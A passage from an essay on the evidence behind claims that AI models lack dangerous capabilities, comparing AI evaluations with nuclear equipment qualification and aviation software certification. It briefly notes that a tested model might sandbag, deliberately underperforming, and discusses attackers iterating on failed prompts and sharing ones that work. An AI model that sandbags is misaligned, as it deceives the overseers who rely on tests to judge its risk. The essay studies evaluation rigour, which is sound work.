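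Users also learn from their failures. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to predict how often a model will succeed at least once in many attempts. The paper explicitly excludes methods in which later attempts draw on earlier ones, such as repairing a program after seeing its error messages. An attacker would use such methods. RAND observed one AI model saving time and money by building on progress that a different model had already made on the same target. A user's 1,000th attempt may therefore be much more likely to succeed than the first, unless the earlier failures have alerted the defenders.

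The chance of success also varies between prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 works 90% of the time and the rest never work, testers who make 50 attempts, each with a different prompt picked at random, have about a 96% chance of seeing only failures. But once one user finds the working prompt and shares it, everyone who has it succeeds 90% of the time. The average success rate of 0.09% would be accurate but a poor guide to the danger.

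In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas models in use answer billions a day, and that much of the risk comes from the few queries most likely to produce a harmful output. They estimated each query's probability of producing such an output, which is often small but not zero, rather than recording only whether it did. They then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

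This method is a clear improvement on counting successes because it can produce a forecast even when a test has no successes. But a factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety case. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, and in the misuse experiments the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's replies.

It is hard to know whether test tasks match real ones. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 queries from real users, and found that the harmful prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Kaur acknowledges that this comparison has limited relevance to attacks, because the real queries came from ordinary users and no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist. Still, a clean record on one set of tasks puts no limit on the success rate for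 another set unless the developer can give a reason to think the two are alike.

### When a failure is strong evidence

A model's failure to show a capability is still good evidence that it lacks the capability if the test would almost certainly have revealed it. Medical reviewers face a similar question when nobody has observed a side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thorough the detection methods were as well as how many patients took part.

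Kaur makes this precise by comparing how likely the same result would be under two hypotheses. For example, a skilled team might bring out a harmful behaviour in 90% of its campaigns against an unsafe model but only 10% against an acceptable one. A failure is then nine times as likely against the acceptable model as against the unsafe one (90% versus 10%), so a single failed campaign is substantial evidence that the model is acceptable. Another team might succeed in 90% of campaigns against unsafe models and 85% against acceptable ones. Its failure is only 1.5 times as likely against an acceptable model (15% versus 10%), so even five failures in a row are weaker evidence than one failure by the first team. These percentages are illustrative.

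To find out how good their methods are, testers need a positive control, a model they already know has the capability. If their methods bring out the capability in that model only occasionally, failing to bring it out in a new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks it. According to Kaur, AI developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them. Even with a positive control, testers could overestimate the strength of this evidence, because the new model might sandbag when the reference model did not.

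AISI's results provide a rough example. Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so it can serve as a positive control. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, never finished in ten attempts with the same budget. If it had the same 30% chance on each attempt, it would have failed all ten less than 3% of the time. The failures are therefore good evidence that Opus 4.6 was worse at this task than Mythos Preview, but weak evidence that it could not do the task at all, because a model with a 5% success rate would fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, so it could do part of the task but was not close to finishing on a typical attempt.

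The reason for a failure also matters. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on the systems that control physical equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at such attacks, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network. A month later, the newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. That does not prove the April version could have done so, since developers often train a model further between versions. But a safety case that relied on the April failure and referred only to "Claude Mythos Preview", without specifying the version, would have been wrong within weeks.

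### A trial that found no significant effect

Inability arguments about biological weapons usually concern a novice working with a model, so the most direct test is to see what novices achieve with one. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public experiment of this kind. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

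The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial doesn't support a claim as strong as "AI models do not help novices do laboratory biology".

With so few completions in either group, chance could have hidden a large effect. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group would succeed, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. They calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

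Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was about an 86% probability that AI helped at least a little. Other results also suggest a modest benefit. 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

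The trial provides evidence against a very large effect. If a developer's threshold for concern were a tenfold increase in novices' success, an interval that ends at 2.62 would be reassuring, at least for these models and these participants. If the threshold were a doubling, the trial would not show whether the effect reaches it. Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect an improvement, and failing to detect one does not show that there is none. To rule out an improvement large enough to matter, a developer has to set the threshold beforehand and then run a trial large enough for the whole interval to fall below it.

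The participants may also have got less out of the models than other people would. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those in the AI group never uploaded an image. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The models dated from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

### Whether the test measures the capability

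The trial also raises a question about written tests, which are much cheaper. AI models had already outperformed experts on such tests about biology and laboratory problems, yet novices who used the models did not complete significantly more of the real work. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts wrote those tests in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Much laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

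The problem is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A written test can be a good measure of what a model knows about virology but a poor measure of how much it helps a beginner. Adding more questions wouldn't solve this. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set, but real tasks don't come from a standard set.

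SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability that OpenAI published in August 2024, shows how scores can be too high or too low. It has 500 problems from real open-source projects. The model must correct the code based on a description of a fault, and its solution is then tested with hidden automatic checks. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before it was included. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit called *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

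The auditors looked at 138 problems that o3, one of OpenAI's models, had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems:

- In 35.5%, the checks demanded particular details that the description never mentioned. In one problem, the checks looked for a function with a specific name, so a perfectly good solution that used another name would fail.
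- In 18.8%, the checks covered extra features that the description had not asked for.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the test, are faulty. If nobody could solve them honestly, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty problems may have caused many of the remaining failures. Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty.

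Scores could also be too high, because the problems and their solutions are public and AI developers train their models on large amounts of public code. OpenAI found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce the original solution or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible from the description alone. For one of them, the model's written reasoning contained information about a later release of the software, including the detail that the checks required.

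The two errors affect different problems and models, and nobody knows their exact size, so they do not simply cancel out. For an inability argument, checks that reject correct answers are the greater danger because, like masks, they hide what a model can do. Memorised answers may lead a developer to take unnecessary precautions, and they make it harder to tell whether a new model has improved.

Replacing a faulty test with a better one isn't easy. In February, OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. By July it had audited that one too, and it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. It estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken. Some rejected correct solutions, while others had checks so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. OpenAI noted that such flaws can misrepresent safety cases.

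Both audits relied on people examining individual problems, because they could not tell from the overall score which failures were genuine. The developer with 50 failed attempts can do the same on a smaller scale by having engineers read the record of each attempt and check that someone with the right skills could have completed the task with the tools provided. If they find that a misconfigured practice server made the break-in impossible, the log contains no evidence about the model's ability, and the developer cannot derive the 5.8% bound or any other from it.

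## How nuclear plants show that equipment will work when called upon

Emergency equipment in a nuclear plant sits idle almost all the time, so engineers must rely on indirect evidence that it would work in an accident. Regulators have written detailed rules for that evidence. In the 1980s, the US regulator found that the usual evidence was inadequate for one common kind of valve.

### What "operable" means

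A US reactor's operating licence includes technical specifications, which set the conditions for running the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, publishes standard versions. Its version for Westinghouse reactors, the *Westinghouse STS*, defines equipment as operable when it is "capable of performing its specified safety function(s)".

Calling equipment operable is a claim about its capability. A pump can be operable without ever having run in an accident, and a pump that ran perfectly last month is inoperable if its motor has since burned out. The definition also covers whatever the equipment depends on, such as emergency power, cooling water and lubrication, so an undamaged pump with no power supply is inoperable too. In *Model Technical Specifications*, an earlier NRC text, Eisenhut had left this supporting equipment implicit in the definition. Because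 the NRC's claim covers the pump and its supports together, it avoids the puzzle that arises over AI models and their tools.

Plant staff check operability with surveillance tests at set intervals. Many of these tests cover only part of a safety function. In some, staff inject a simulated signal as close to a sensor as practicable and check the devices that should respond to it. In others, they check the logic circuits and relays further along. They may also measure a safety system's response time in overlapping steps, provided that the steps together cover everything from the first abnormal reading to the moment the valves are in position and the pumps are up to pressure. Staff therefore often infer from tests of the parts that the whole system would work. That inference can be wrong if a part behaves differently under the loads of a real accident.

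If a test shows that equipment cannot do its job, the equipment is inoperable. The plant may then no longer meet one of its "limiting conditions for operation", the minimum requirements for running safely. For each such case, the specifications list what staff must do and how long they have. Typically they must repair the equipment or, failing that, shut the reactor down.

Staff may also find equipment that has deteriorated but might still work. A senior operator on the shift must then judge whether there is "reasonable assurance" that it can perform its function, a standard in the NRC's draft guidance for inspectors. If the fault might endanger the public, the NRC expects staff to put the plant in a safe condition, even if no regulation or licence document discusses the fault.

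Unlike a failed test, a missed test provides no evidence about whether the equipment works. *Missed Surveillance Requirements* (Davis, 2000), an industry proposal to change the rule on missed tests, reports that the standard specifications then allowed a delay of up to 24 hours after one. Some delay is reasonable because forgetting to test a pump doesn't damage it. But the last successful test becomes weaker evidence as time passes, so the delay needs a limit.

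### Qualifying equipment for an accident

Plants run surveillance tests during normal operation or shutdown, so equipment that passes them might still fail in the steam and radiation of an accident. Before a plant relies on a type of equipment, engineers therefore have to show that it will perform its function under accident conditions, a process called qualification. Before 1971, according to the NRC, qualification was based on the high industrial quality of the components. The current US rule for electric equipment, section 50.49 of the federal energy regulations, requires much more. It is published in the eCFR, the online edition of the regulations, as *Environmental qualification of electric equipment important to safety for nuclear power plants*.

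The rule covers equipment that has to work during or after a design basis accident, an accident that the plant's designers must plan for. It excludes equipment in places where conditions would never become much harsher than normal, and other rules cover earthquakes.

For an electric motor inside the building that surrounds the reactor, for example, the plant's owner first specifies what the motor must do in an accident, and at what voltage, frequency and load. The owner then works out the conditions at the motor's location, including how temperature and pressure would change over time in the most severe accident in which the plant needs the motor. Humidity, chemical sprays and flooding may also matter. The radiation dose must include what the motor would absorb over its installed life as well as during the accident.

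The owner can then qualify the motor in any of four ways:

- by testing an identical motor under identical conditions, or under similar conditions with an analysis to show that the motor is acceptable
- by testing a similar motor, with a supporting analysis
- from experience with identical or similar motors under similar conditions, with a supporting analysis
- by analysis combined with partial data from type tests (tests on a sample that represents the whole type), if the data support the analysis's assumptions and conclusions

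Every method requires an analysis, except the first when both the motor and the conditions are identical. Analysis without any test data is not one of the listed methods. Experience counts only if the conditions were similar, so thirty years of normal running would not qualify a motor for an accident. The rule therefore requires an explicit argument whenever the evidence comes from different equipment or conditions than the claim covers. Feakins and colleagues found no such argument in the AI framework described in the first section.

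An accident could happen in the last week of the motor's life, so engineers must age the test motor to its end-of-life condition before they test it. They often do this with heat, which speeds up the chemical reactions that make insulation brittle. The Arrhenius equation, a standard formula in chemistry, gives the speed-up:

speed-up = exp[(*E*/*k*)(1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)]

Here *T*₁ is the normal temperature and *T*₂ the oven temperature, both in kelvin, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and *E* is the activation energy, which depends on the material. If *E* is 1.0 electronvolt, about 24 days at 120°C are equivalent to 40 years at 50°C. If *E* is really 0.8, the same 24 days are equivalent to only about 11 years. The engineers can trust the result only if they know the material's chemistry well. Heat is only one cause of ageing, and the rule requires them to consider every significant type of degradation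 and cases where two stresses together do more damage than either would alone.

If engineers cannot feasibly age the motor to the end of its installed life, they may age it to a shorter "designated life". The owner must replace or refurbish the motor at the end of that period, unless continuing qualification work shows that it can last longer. The evidence supports the claim only up to the end of the motor's qualified life.

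The rule also requires margins for unquantified uncertainties, such as inaccurate test instruments and variation between manufactured items. For example, an engineer might test the motor at a higher temperature than the accident analysis predicts. Any caution already built into that analysis can count towards the margin only if the engineer can quantify it and show that it is enough.

### Valves that passed their tests

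A motor-operated valve uses an electric motor to move a disc or gate that opens or closes a pipe. A torque switch cuts off the motor when the resistance reaches a set level, to prevent damage. If the setting is too low, the motor may stop before the valve has closed against a strong flow.

Under the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code, plant staff routinely opened and closed each valve and timed it, usually with no pressure or flow in the pipe. The test exercised the valve, and a change in the time could be a sign of wear. But it could not show whether the motor was strong enough to close the valve in an accident.

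In 1985, the NRC recommended that operators check the switch settings of valves in several systems. The results suggested that, without further measures, valves would fail under accident conditions much more often than previously estimated. In June 1989, the agency sent every nuclear plant operator in the country a letter titled *Safety-Related Motor-Operated Valve Testing and Surveillance*, better known as Generic Letter 89-10. The letter concluded that the routine test alone could not assure that a valve would work under design-basis conditions, including accidents.

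Operators could not simply calculate the missing load either. In NRC-sponsored tests, engineers ran valves typical of those in many plants against realistic flows. The NRC (1990) told operators the following year that the valves needed more thrust than standard industry calculations predicted. The calculations had assumed too little friction.

Generic Letter 89-10 asked operators to do the following for each valve:

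1. Work out the greatest pressure difference that the valve would face, in normal operation and in abnormal events.
2. Set the switches for that pressure, allowing for the possibility that the motor receives less than its normal voltage.
3. Test the valve at that pressure or flow where practicable. Where it is not, record the reason and the alternative.
4. Check the switch settings after maintenance and periodically afterwards.

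For step 3, the best alternative was to compare the valve with others that had passed a test under design-basis conditions. If no such results existed, operators could extrapolate from the best data available, but only until they got test results. The NRC was cautious about extrapolation because early results left it unclear whether tests at low or moderate pressure could be extrapolated to accident conditions. The NRC did not recommend that operators simulate a pipe break, but their analyses had to consider one if the plant relied on the valve to isolate the break.

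Operators had to repeat the test in step 3 only if someone had replaced the valve or changed it so much that the old results no longer represented it. For step 4, confirming that nobody had moved the switches was not enough, because a valve may need more force as it wears, and the original setting can then be wrong.

Seven years later, the NRC's *Periodic Verification of Design-Basis Capability of Safety-Related Motor-Operated Valves* (1996) summarised what operators had found. Some valves had failed in the new tests. Others had worked, but analysis of the results showed that they might still have failed in an accident. Valves that appeared identical sometimes needed significantly different amounts of thrust, so testing one item may not show that a similar one will work.

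The NRC nevertheless did not conclude that tests under flow were the best periodic check, partly because such tests had damaged some valves. A valve will close if its motor delivers more thrust than is needed to close it against the flow. With suitable instruments, a test without flow can measure the thrust delivered but not the thrust needed. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, ran its own valve tests and developed a method for predicting the thrust needed. The NRC approved the method in March 1996, having earlier found that no operator had adequately justified relying only on tests without flow. Tests without flow could therefore help show what a valve would do in an accident, but only when combined with a good model of how flow affects the valve.

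### How often protection software may fail

Many reactors have a protection system that shuts them down when sensor readings become dangerous, and some of these systems run on software. Software doesn't wear out as a valve does. According to *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at ONR, the UK nuclear regulator, software fails when inputs lead the program to a part that already contains a fault. Identical copies may receive the same inputs and fail together, so adding a second copy improves reliability only to a limited extent.

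Engineers measure the reliability of standby equipment by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when the plant needs it. For systems that operate continuously, they use failure rates over time instead. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a reactor whose software-based protection system was meant to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. This target was fairly modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simple backup that used no software.

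The reactor's owner had a simulator that could produce realistic demands, and proposed testing the system on 5,000 of them with no failures allowed. At least 4,603 are needed for 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, because a system that fails once in 1,000 has about a 1% chance of handling that many in a row. The same formula gave the upper bound for a model's 50 failed attempts, except that here every trial has to be a success.

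Passing this test does not show that the failure probability is exactly one in 1,000 or that the system will survive the next year. Littlewood and Wright call it "dangerously misleading" to treat 99% confidence as near certainty, because the calculation does not show how unreliable the system might be in the remaining 1% of cases.

They were mainly interested in what to do if the system fails during the test. Engineers must fix the fault, and the obvious next step is to run the same test again. But an early failure is evidence that the software is poor, and repeating the same test ignores it. Even if nobody fixed anything, a system would eventually pass if engineers kept testing it. One that fails once in 1,000 demands would have about a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 tests. Littlewood and Wright instead calculate the length of the next test from all the results so far:

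| When the first failure occurs | Failure-free demands needed after the fix |
|---|---|
| On the 1st demand | 6,634 |
| On the 1,000th demand | 5,635 |
| On the 2,033rd demand | 4,602 |
| On the 4,602nd demand | 2,033 |

The original requirement is 4,602 demands instead of 4,603 because every failure probability is treated as equally likely before the test. A late failure shortens the second test because the system had already handled thousands of demands correctly. The rule does not allow for the fix introducing a worse fault.

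The calculation also depends on how engineers run the test. ONR expects the simulated demands to represent those the system will meet and to occur in the same proportions. Each test must start with the system in the same state, and its configuration should match the one in the plant. Engineers also need a reliable way to judge whether each response was correct, which can be difficult.

For a failure probability of one in 10,000, the number of failure-free tests rises to about 46,000. ONR regards one in 10,000 as the best anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. To claim more, a plant needs a second system. At Sizewell B, a British plant, failure probabilities of one in 1,000 for the primary system and one in 10,000 for the secondary system typically combined to give one in ten million. Multiplying the two is valid only if the systems don't tend to fail on the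 same demands. ONR says it is still an open question how to show this for two complex computer systems, so for very high reliability it normally expects the second system to be simple hardware.

### The UK's two-part approach

ONR highly recommends statistical testing but doesn't accept it as the main evidence for safety software. It expects a safety case to have two sound parts, or "legs", although a stronger argument in one may reduce what ONR requires of the other.

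"Production excellence" is about how the supplier made the system. The supplier should have followed current design standards, managed quality properly and tested every function. People who did not specify or design the system should check it against its specification. The plant then tests the installed system on site, perhaps for 12 months for a reactor's most important safety systems.

In "independent confidence-building", a team with no ties to the supplier checks the final software, preferably by different methods from the supplier's. The team usually uses static analysis, examining the source code without running it. It also reviews the supplier's tests and may run statistical tests of its own.

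If the independent team finds many faults, ONR expects the plant's operator to correct them, re-examine the production process for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system is sound. The same process produced the rest of the software, so each fault is a reason to suspect that others remain.

### From proving presence to proving absence

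AI developers could adopt several of these practices now. A developer could specify the conditions its claim covers and explain every difference between those conditions and the test conditions. It could also give the claim a designated life, such as six months, after which the claim would lapse unless new tests with the latest tools supported it. Littlewood and Wright's warning also applies when a model succeeds at a harmful task and the developer retrains it until it passes the original test. That pass is weaker evidence than passing the first time would have been.

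AI developers would find it harder to copy the engineers' use of physics. The ageing calculation and the valve model both relate test results to conditions that the engineers did not reproduce. AI developers have no comparably well-established law for predicting how a model that fails with one set of tools would perform with better tools. Extrapolations such as Jones and colleagues' forecasts can predict some behaviour beyond the test, but only for queries drawn from the same distribution.

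Engineers also qualify a fixed design, whereas AI developers often change a model after testing it, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. But AI developers have one advantage, because copies of a model have identical parameters, while valves built to the same design can differ.

The most important difference is that a developer making an inability argument has to show absence rather than presence, which reverses what counts as a cautious test:

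| | Equipment that must work | A model that must be unable |
|---|---|---|
| Result that supports the safety claim | Success | Failure |
| A cautious test | Is harsher than the expected accident | Gives the model more help than an attacker could |
| A misleadingly reassuring test | Is too easy | Is too hard, or broken |

If a faulty test rig makes a good motor fail, the owner has a strong reason to investigate, because the motor cannot be qualified. An AI developer has less reason to investigate when a misconfigured server makes a capable model fail, because failure is the result the developer hoped for. The routine valve test misled people in the opposite way, because it was too easy.

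Harsh conditions are also easier to specify than helpful ones. Engineers can usually calculate the greatest pressure that a valve will face, and a valve that closes against it will normally close against less. The help that an attacker might give a model has no equivalent maximum. Developers also can't easily copy the 4,603 demands, because an attacker can search for the request that works. A simulator can reproduce the expected mix of reactor faults because the timing of a pipe break doesn't depend on when the protection system is weakest.

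Nuclear engineers also sometimes have to show that a system will not do something. A protection system must not act when nothing is wrong, because doing so could itself start an accident. ONR cites a definition of dynamic testing (running a system to see what it does) that includes demonstrating "the absence of unwanted behaviour". Besides testing, engineers can compare the software with a detailed specification and analyse its source code for faults that no test has triggered. An independent team with full access to an AI model could read all its parameters, but there is no established way to work out from them which harmful tasks the model would fail.

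## How aviation certifies what testing cannot reach

Aviation regulators require some failures to be so rare that no test programme could last long enough to confirm it. Certifying an aircraft therefore always means inferring, from what engineers have observed, how it will behave under loads or over periods they have not observed. For structures, physics and a long record of checked predictions support that inference. For software, it rests mainly on evidence of how carefully people wrote and checked the program, which is a much weaker guide to how often it will fail.

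### When a calculation may replace a test

US rules for large aeroplanes start from the limit load, the greatest load engineers expect a structure to meet in service. Engineers normally multiply this by a safety factor of 1.5 to get the ultimate load (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). If the worst expected gust or manoeuvre would put 200 tonnes of force on a wing, the wing must carry 200 tonnes without harmful permanent bending and 300 tonnes without breaking. In a static test, engineers hold the ultimate load for at least three seconds. The eCFR gives the same minimum for large helicopters.

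If the engineers are right about the limit load, the wing will never carry 300 tonnes in service. The extra 100 tonnes allows for them being somewhat wrong about the weather or the wing. The tested part may also happen to be stronger than others from the same factory, and the rules deal with this separately. According to *AC 25.307-1*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), since 1970 manufacturers have had to correct for this when they test a flight structure that has no second path to carry the load.

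A manufacturer has to show that an airplane's structure is strong enough in every critical loading condition, and it can't test a wing to destruction for each one. *§ 25.307* of the Code of Federal Regulations lets manufacturers use calculation instead, but only for kinds of structure for which "experience has shown this method to be reliable". The FAA says the basic intent of this rule has not changed since the early 1940s.

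The permission applies to a method only when it is used on the class of structures for which it has proved reliable. A company that has correctly predicted the strength of aluminium wings for decades may calculate the strength of the next one instead of testing it. If the company switches to a material that behaves differently, it has to test, because its record with aluminium no longer applies. Even then, the test may not need to reach the ultimate load. The FAA's *Harmonization of Airworthiness Standards* proposed accepting a "sufficient" level of testing, in some cases below ultimate, and the current rule requires loads high enough to verify how the structure would behave up to the required level.

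The estimate of the limit load also needs evidence, because a wing that can withstand the predicted loads could still fail if real gusts are twice as strong as expected. *CS 25.301 Loads*, a European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rule, requires manufacturers to check their methods of predicting loads against measurements in flight, unless they can show that the methods are reliable.

An AI developer that wants to extrapolate from its tests could try to build the same kind of record. Before each release, it would predict how much better the model would do with stronger prompts and tools, and afterwards publish how the prediction turned out. After enough correct predictions, a reviewer would have some reason to trust the next one. But models change much faster than wing designs, and it is unclear how similar a new model has to be to the old ones for the record to apply.

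### One failure in a billion hours

For aircraft systems such as flight controls and hydraulics, Section 25.1309 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires any failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable". By convention, this means about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours.

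According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the figure comes from the overall objective that system failures should cause less than one accident in 10 million flight hours. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each may contribute only a hundredth of that rate, or one accident in a billion flight hours.

The target makes more sense for a fleet than for one aircraft. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they accumulate 90 million hours. A failure condition that just met the target would have about a 9% chance of ever occurring in that fleet.

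Manufacturers show compliance by analysis, with tests where necessary. For mechanical and electrical parts, the analysis can combine failure rates that people have actually measured. Suppose that an aircraft has two hydraulic pumps, that either one is enough to fly it, and that each fails once in 100,000 hours. Airlines can confirm that rate from experience. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same one-hour flight is about one in 10 billion:

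(1/100,000) × (1/100,000) = 1/10,000,000,000

Nobody has observed the one-in-10-billion chance of both pumps failing, and the figure is wrong if a single event, such as a fire, can disable both. The FAA doesn't rely on such numbers alone. Its *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) told engineers to assume that any single element could fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and to make sure that the aircraft could still land safely. A manufacturer therefore can't leave out the second pump by claiming that the first will almost never fail.

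AI developers could copy this practice more easily than the statistics. A developer that believes its model can't help with some catastrophic harm could suppose that the belief is false and ask what else would prevent the harm. If nothing would, the whole safety case depends on one claim that is hard to test.

### Why testing cannot confirm the target for software

The calculation for the pumps doesn't work for software, because identical copies of a program can fail together. So engineers would have to show directly that the program meets the target. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that no statistical method could show this with a realistic amount of testing.

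By the earlier shortcut, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. That is roughly 342,000 years on one computer, or 342 years on 1,000 computers. Much faster simulation could shorten the wait, but the engineers could hardly be sure, to one in a billion, that the simulated flights matched real ones.

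Butler and Finelli examined two ways around the difficulty. One is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the times at which testers found and fixed earlier faults. This still requires too much testing, because each remaining fault tends to take longer to find than the one before.

The other is to have separate teams write different versions of the program, so that the versions would not share faults. If two versions each failed independently once in 100,000 hours, the pair would do as well as the two pumps. But engineers could confirm the independence only by observing how rarely both versions fail at once, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same level. An experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986 also gave evidence against independence. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran each on a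 million inputs. Versions failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict, presumably because different people find the same parts of a problem hard.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a person should believe after seeing a program run for a long time without failing. Suppose that, before the test, the person considers every possible failure rate equally likely. The program then runs for *T* hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another *t* hours without one is

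*T* / (*T* + *t*)

If *t* equals *T*, the answer is one half, so a program that has run without failure for 1,000 hours has only an even chance of getting through the next 1,000. The chance is this low because a clean record is compatible with many failure rates, as are the model's 50 failed attempts.

The result is rough because it depends on the starting assumption. A person who trusted the programmers could begin with more confidence, which in this formula is like adding imaginary failure-free hours to *T*. But *T* has to be about a billion hours before the person can conclude that the chance of failure in the next hour is one in a billion. A year of real testing supplies only 8,760 of those hours, so nearly all of them would be imaginary, and the person would have had to believe the conclusion before the test began.

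An AI safety case can have the same problem. Suppose a developer claims that a user has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting a model to do something, and its evidence is a few thousand failed attempts. Most of the developer's confidence must then come from something other than those attempts, and the developer should explain what it is.

### What the software standard requires instead

Since testing can't show that flight software is reliable enough, regulators accept evidence about how people developed it. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE published as ED-12C. A manufacturer assigns each program a level, from A if its failure could be catastrophic to E if its failure would not affect safety. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet: 71 at level A, 26 at level D and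 none at level E.

Many of the objectives concern traceability. The developers write down what the program must do, break this into detailed requirements, and link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also look for code that isn't linked to any requirement, since it might do something nobody intended. At level A, people other than the original developers must do many of the checks.

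The standard also sets out how thoroughly tests must exercise the code. At level A, they must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For example, a program might raise the panels that slow an aircraft after landing only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has armed the system. Three tests are enough, one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true. With ten such conditions, eleven tests can be enough, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

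None of this produces a failure rate. DO-178C states that a software level doesn't imply one, so engineers can't enter "level A" into a calculation as they would a pump's measured failure rate. The standard also gives no guidance on predicting reliability from features of the code or its development. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's reason, that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

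A team can follow a good process and still produce a bad program. The developers may misunderstand how the aircraft behaves, write a wrong requirement, and then implement and test it perfectly. It is also unclear how much safety each objective adds. Littlewood and Strigini's *Software Reliability and Dependability* lists bringing "some rigour" to the use of evidence about process among its research priorities. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

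In practice the approach seems to have worked fairly well, since investigators have traced very few airliner accidents to code that departed from its requirements. There is also a better argument for it than the record alone. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start from the idea that good development mainly gives people confidence that a program contains no faults at all. If that confidence is *q*, and a faulty program would fail on each flight with probability *p*, then

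chance of *n* flights without a failure = *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)^*n*

The probability that the program never fails stays at or above *q*, however many flights there are. If *q* is 90%, the program has at least a 90% chance of never failing in the life of the fleet. A clean test record gives no such lower limit, because *T*/(*T* + *t*) keeps falling as *t* grows. Evidence about process can therefore support a claim about the distant future that testing can't, provided someone can justify the value of *q*. Rushby and colleagues proposed experiments to test the theory.

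In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop agrees that testing can't show that avionics software meets its reliability target, but argues that the software may not need to be so reliable by itself. A failure in flight doesn't always cause an accident, because pilots or other systems may cope with it, and engineers correct a fault once they learn of it. A fault can therefore cause few accidents in total even if it was fairly likely to cause a failure. This reasoning would also apply to an AI model that its developer can correct or withdraw, but hardly to one whose parameters anyone can download.

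Even experienced assessors get these judgments wrong. In his June 2025 talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini said that the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong", and he didn't blame this on bad faith.

### Software that had worked on another rocket

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. The European Space Agency and the French space agency set up an inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, published that July, traced the loss to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

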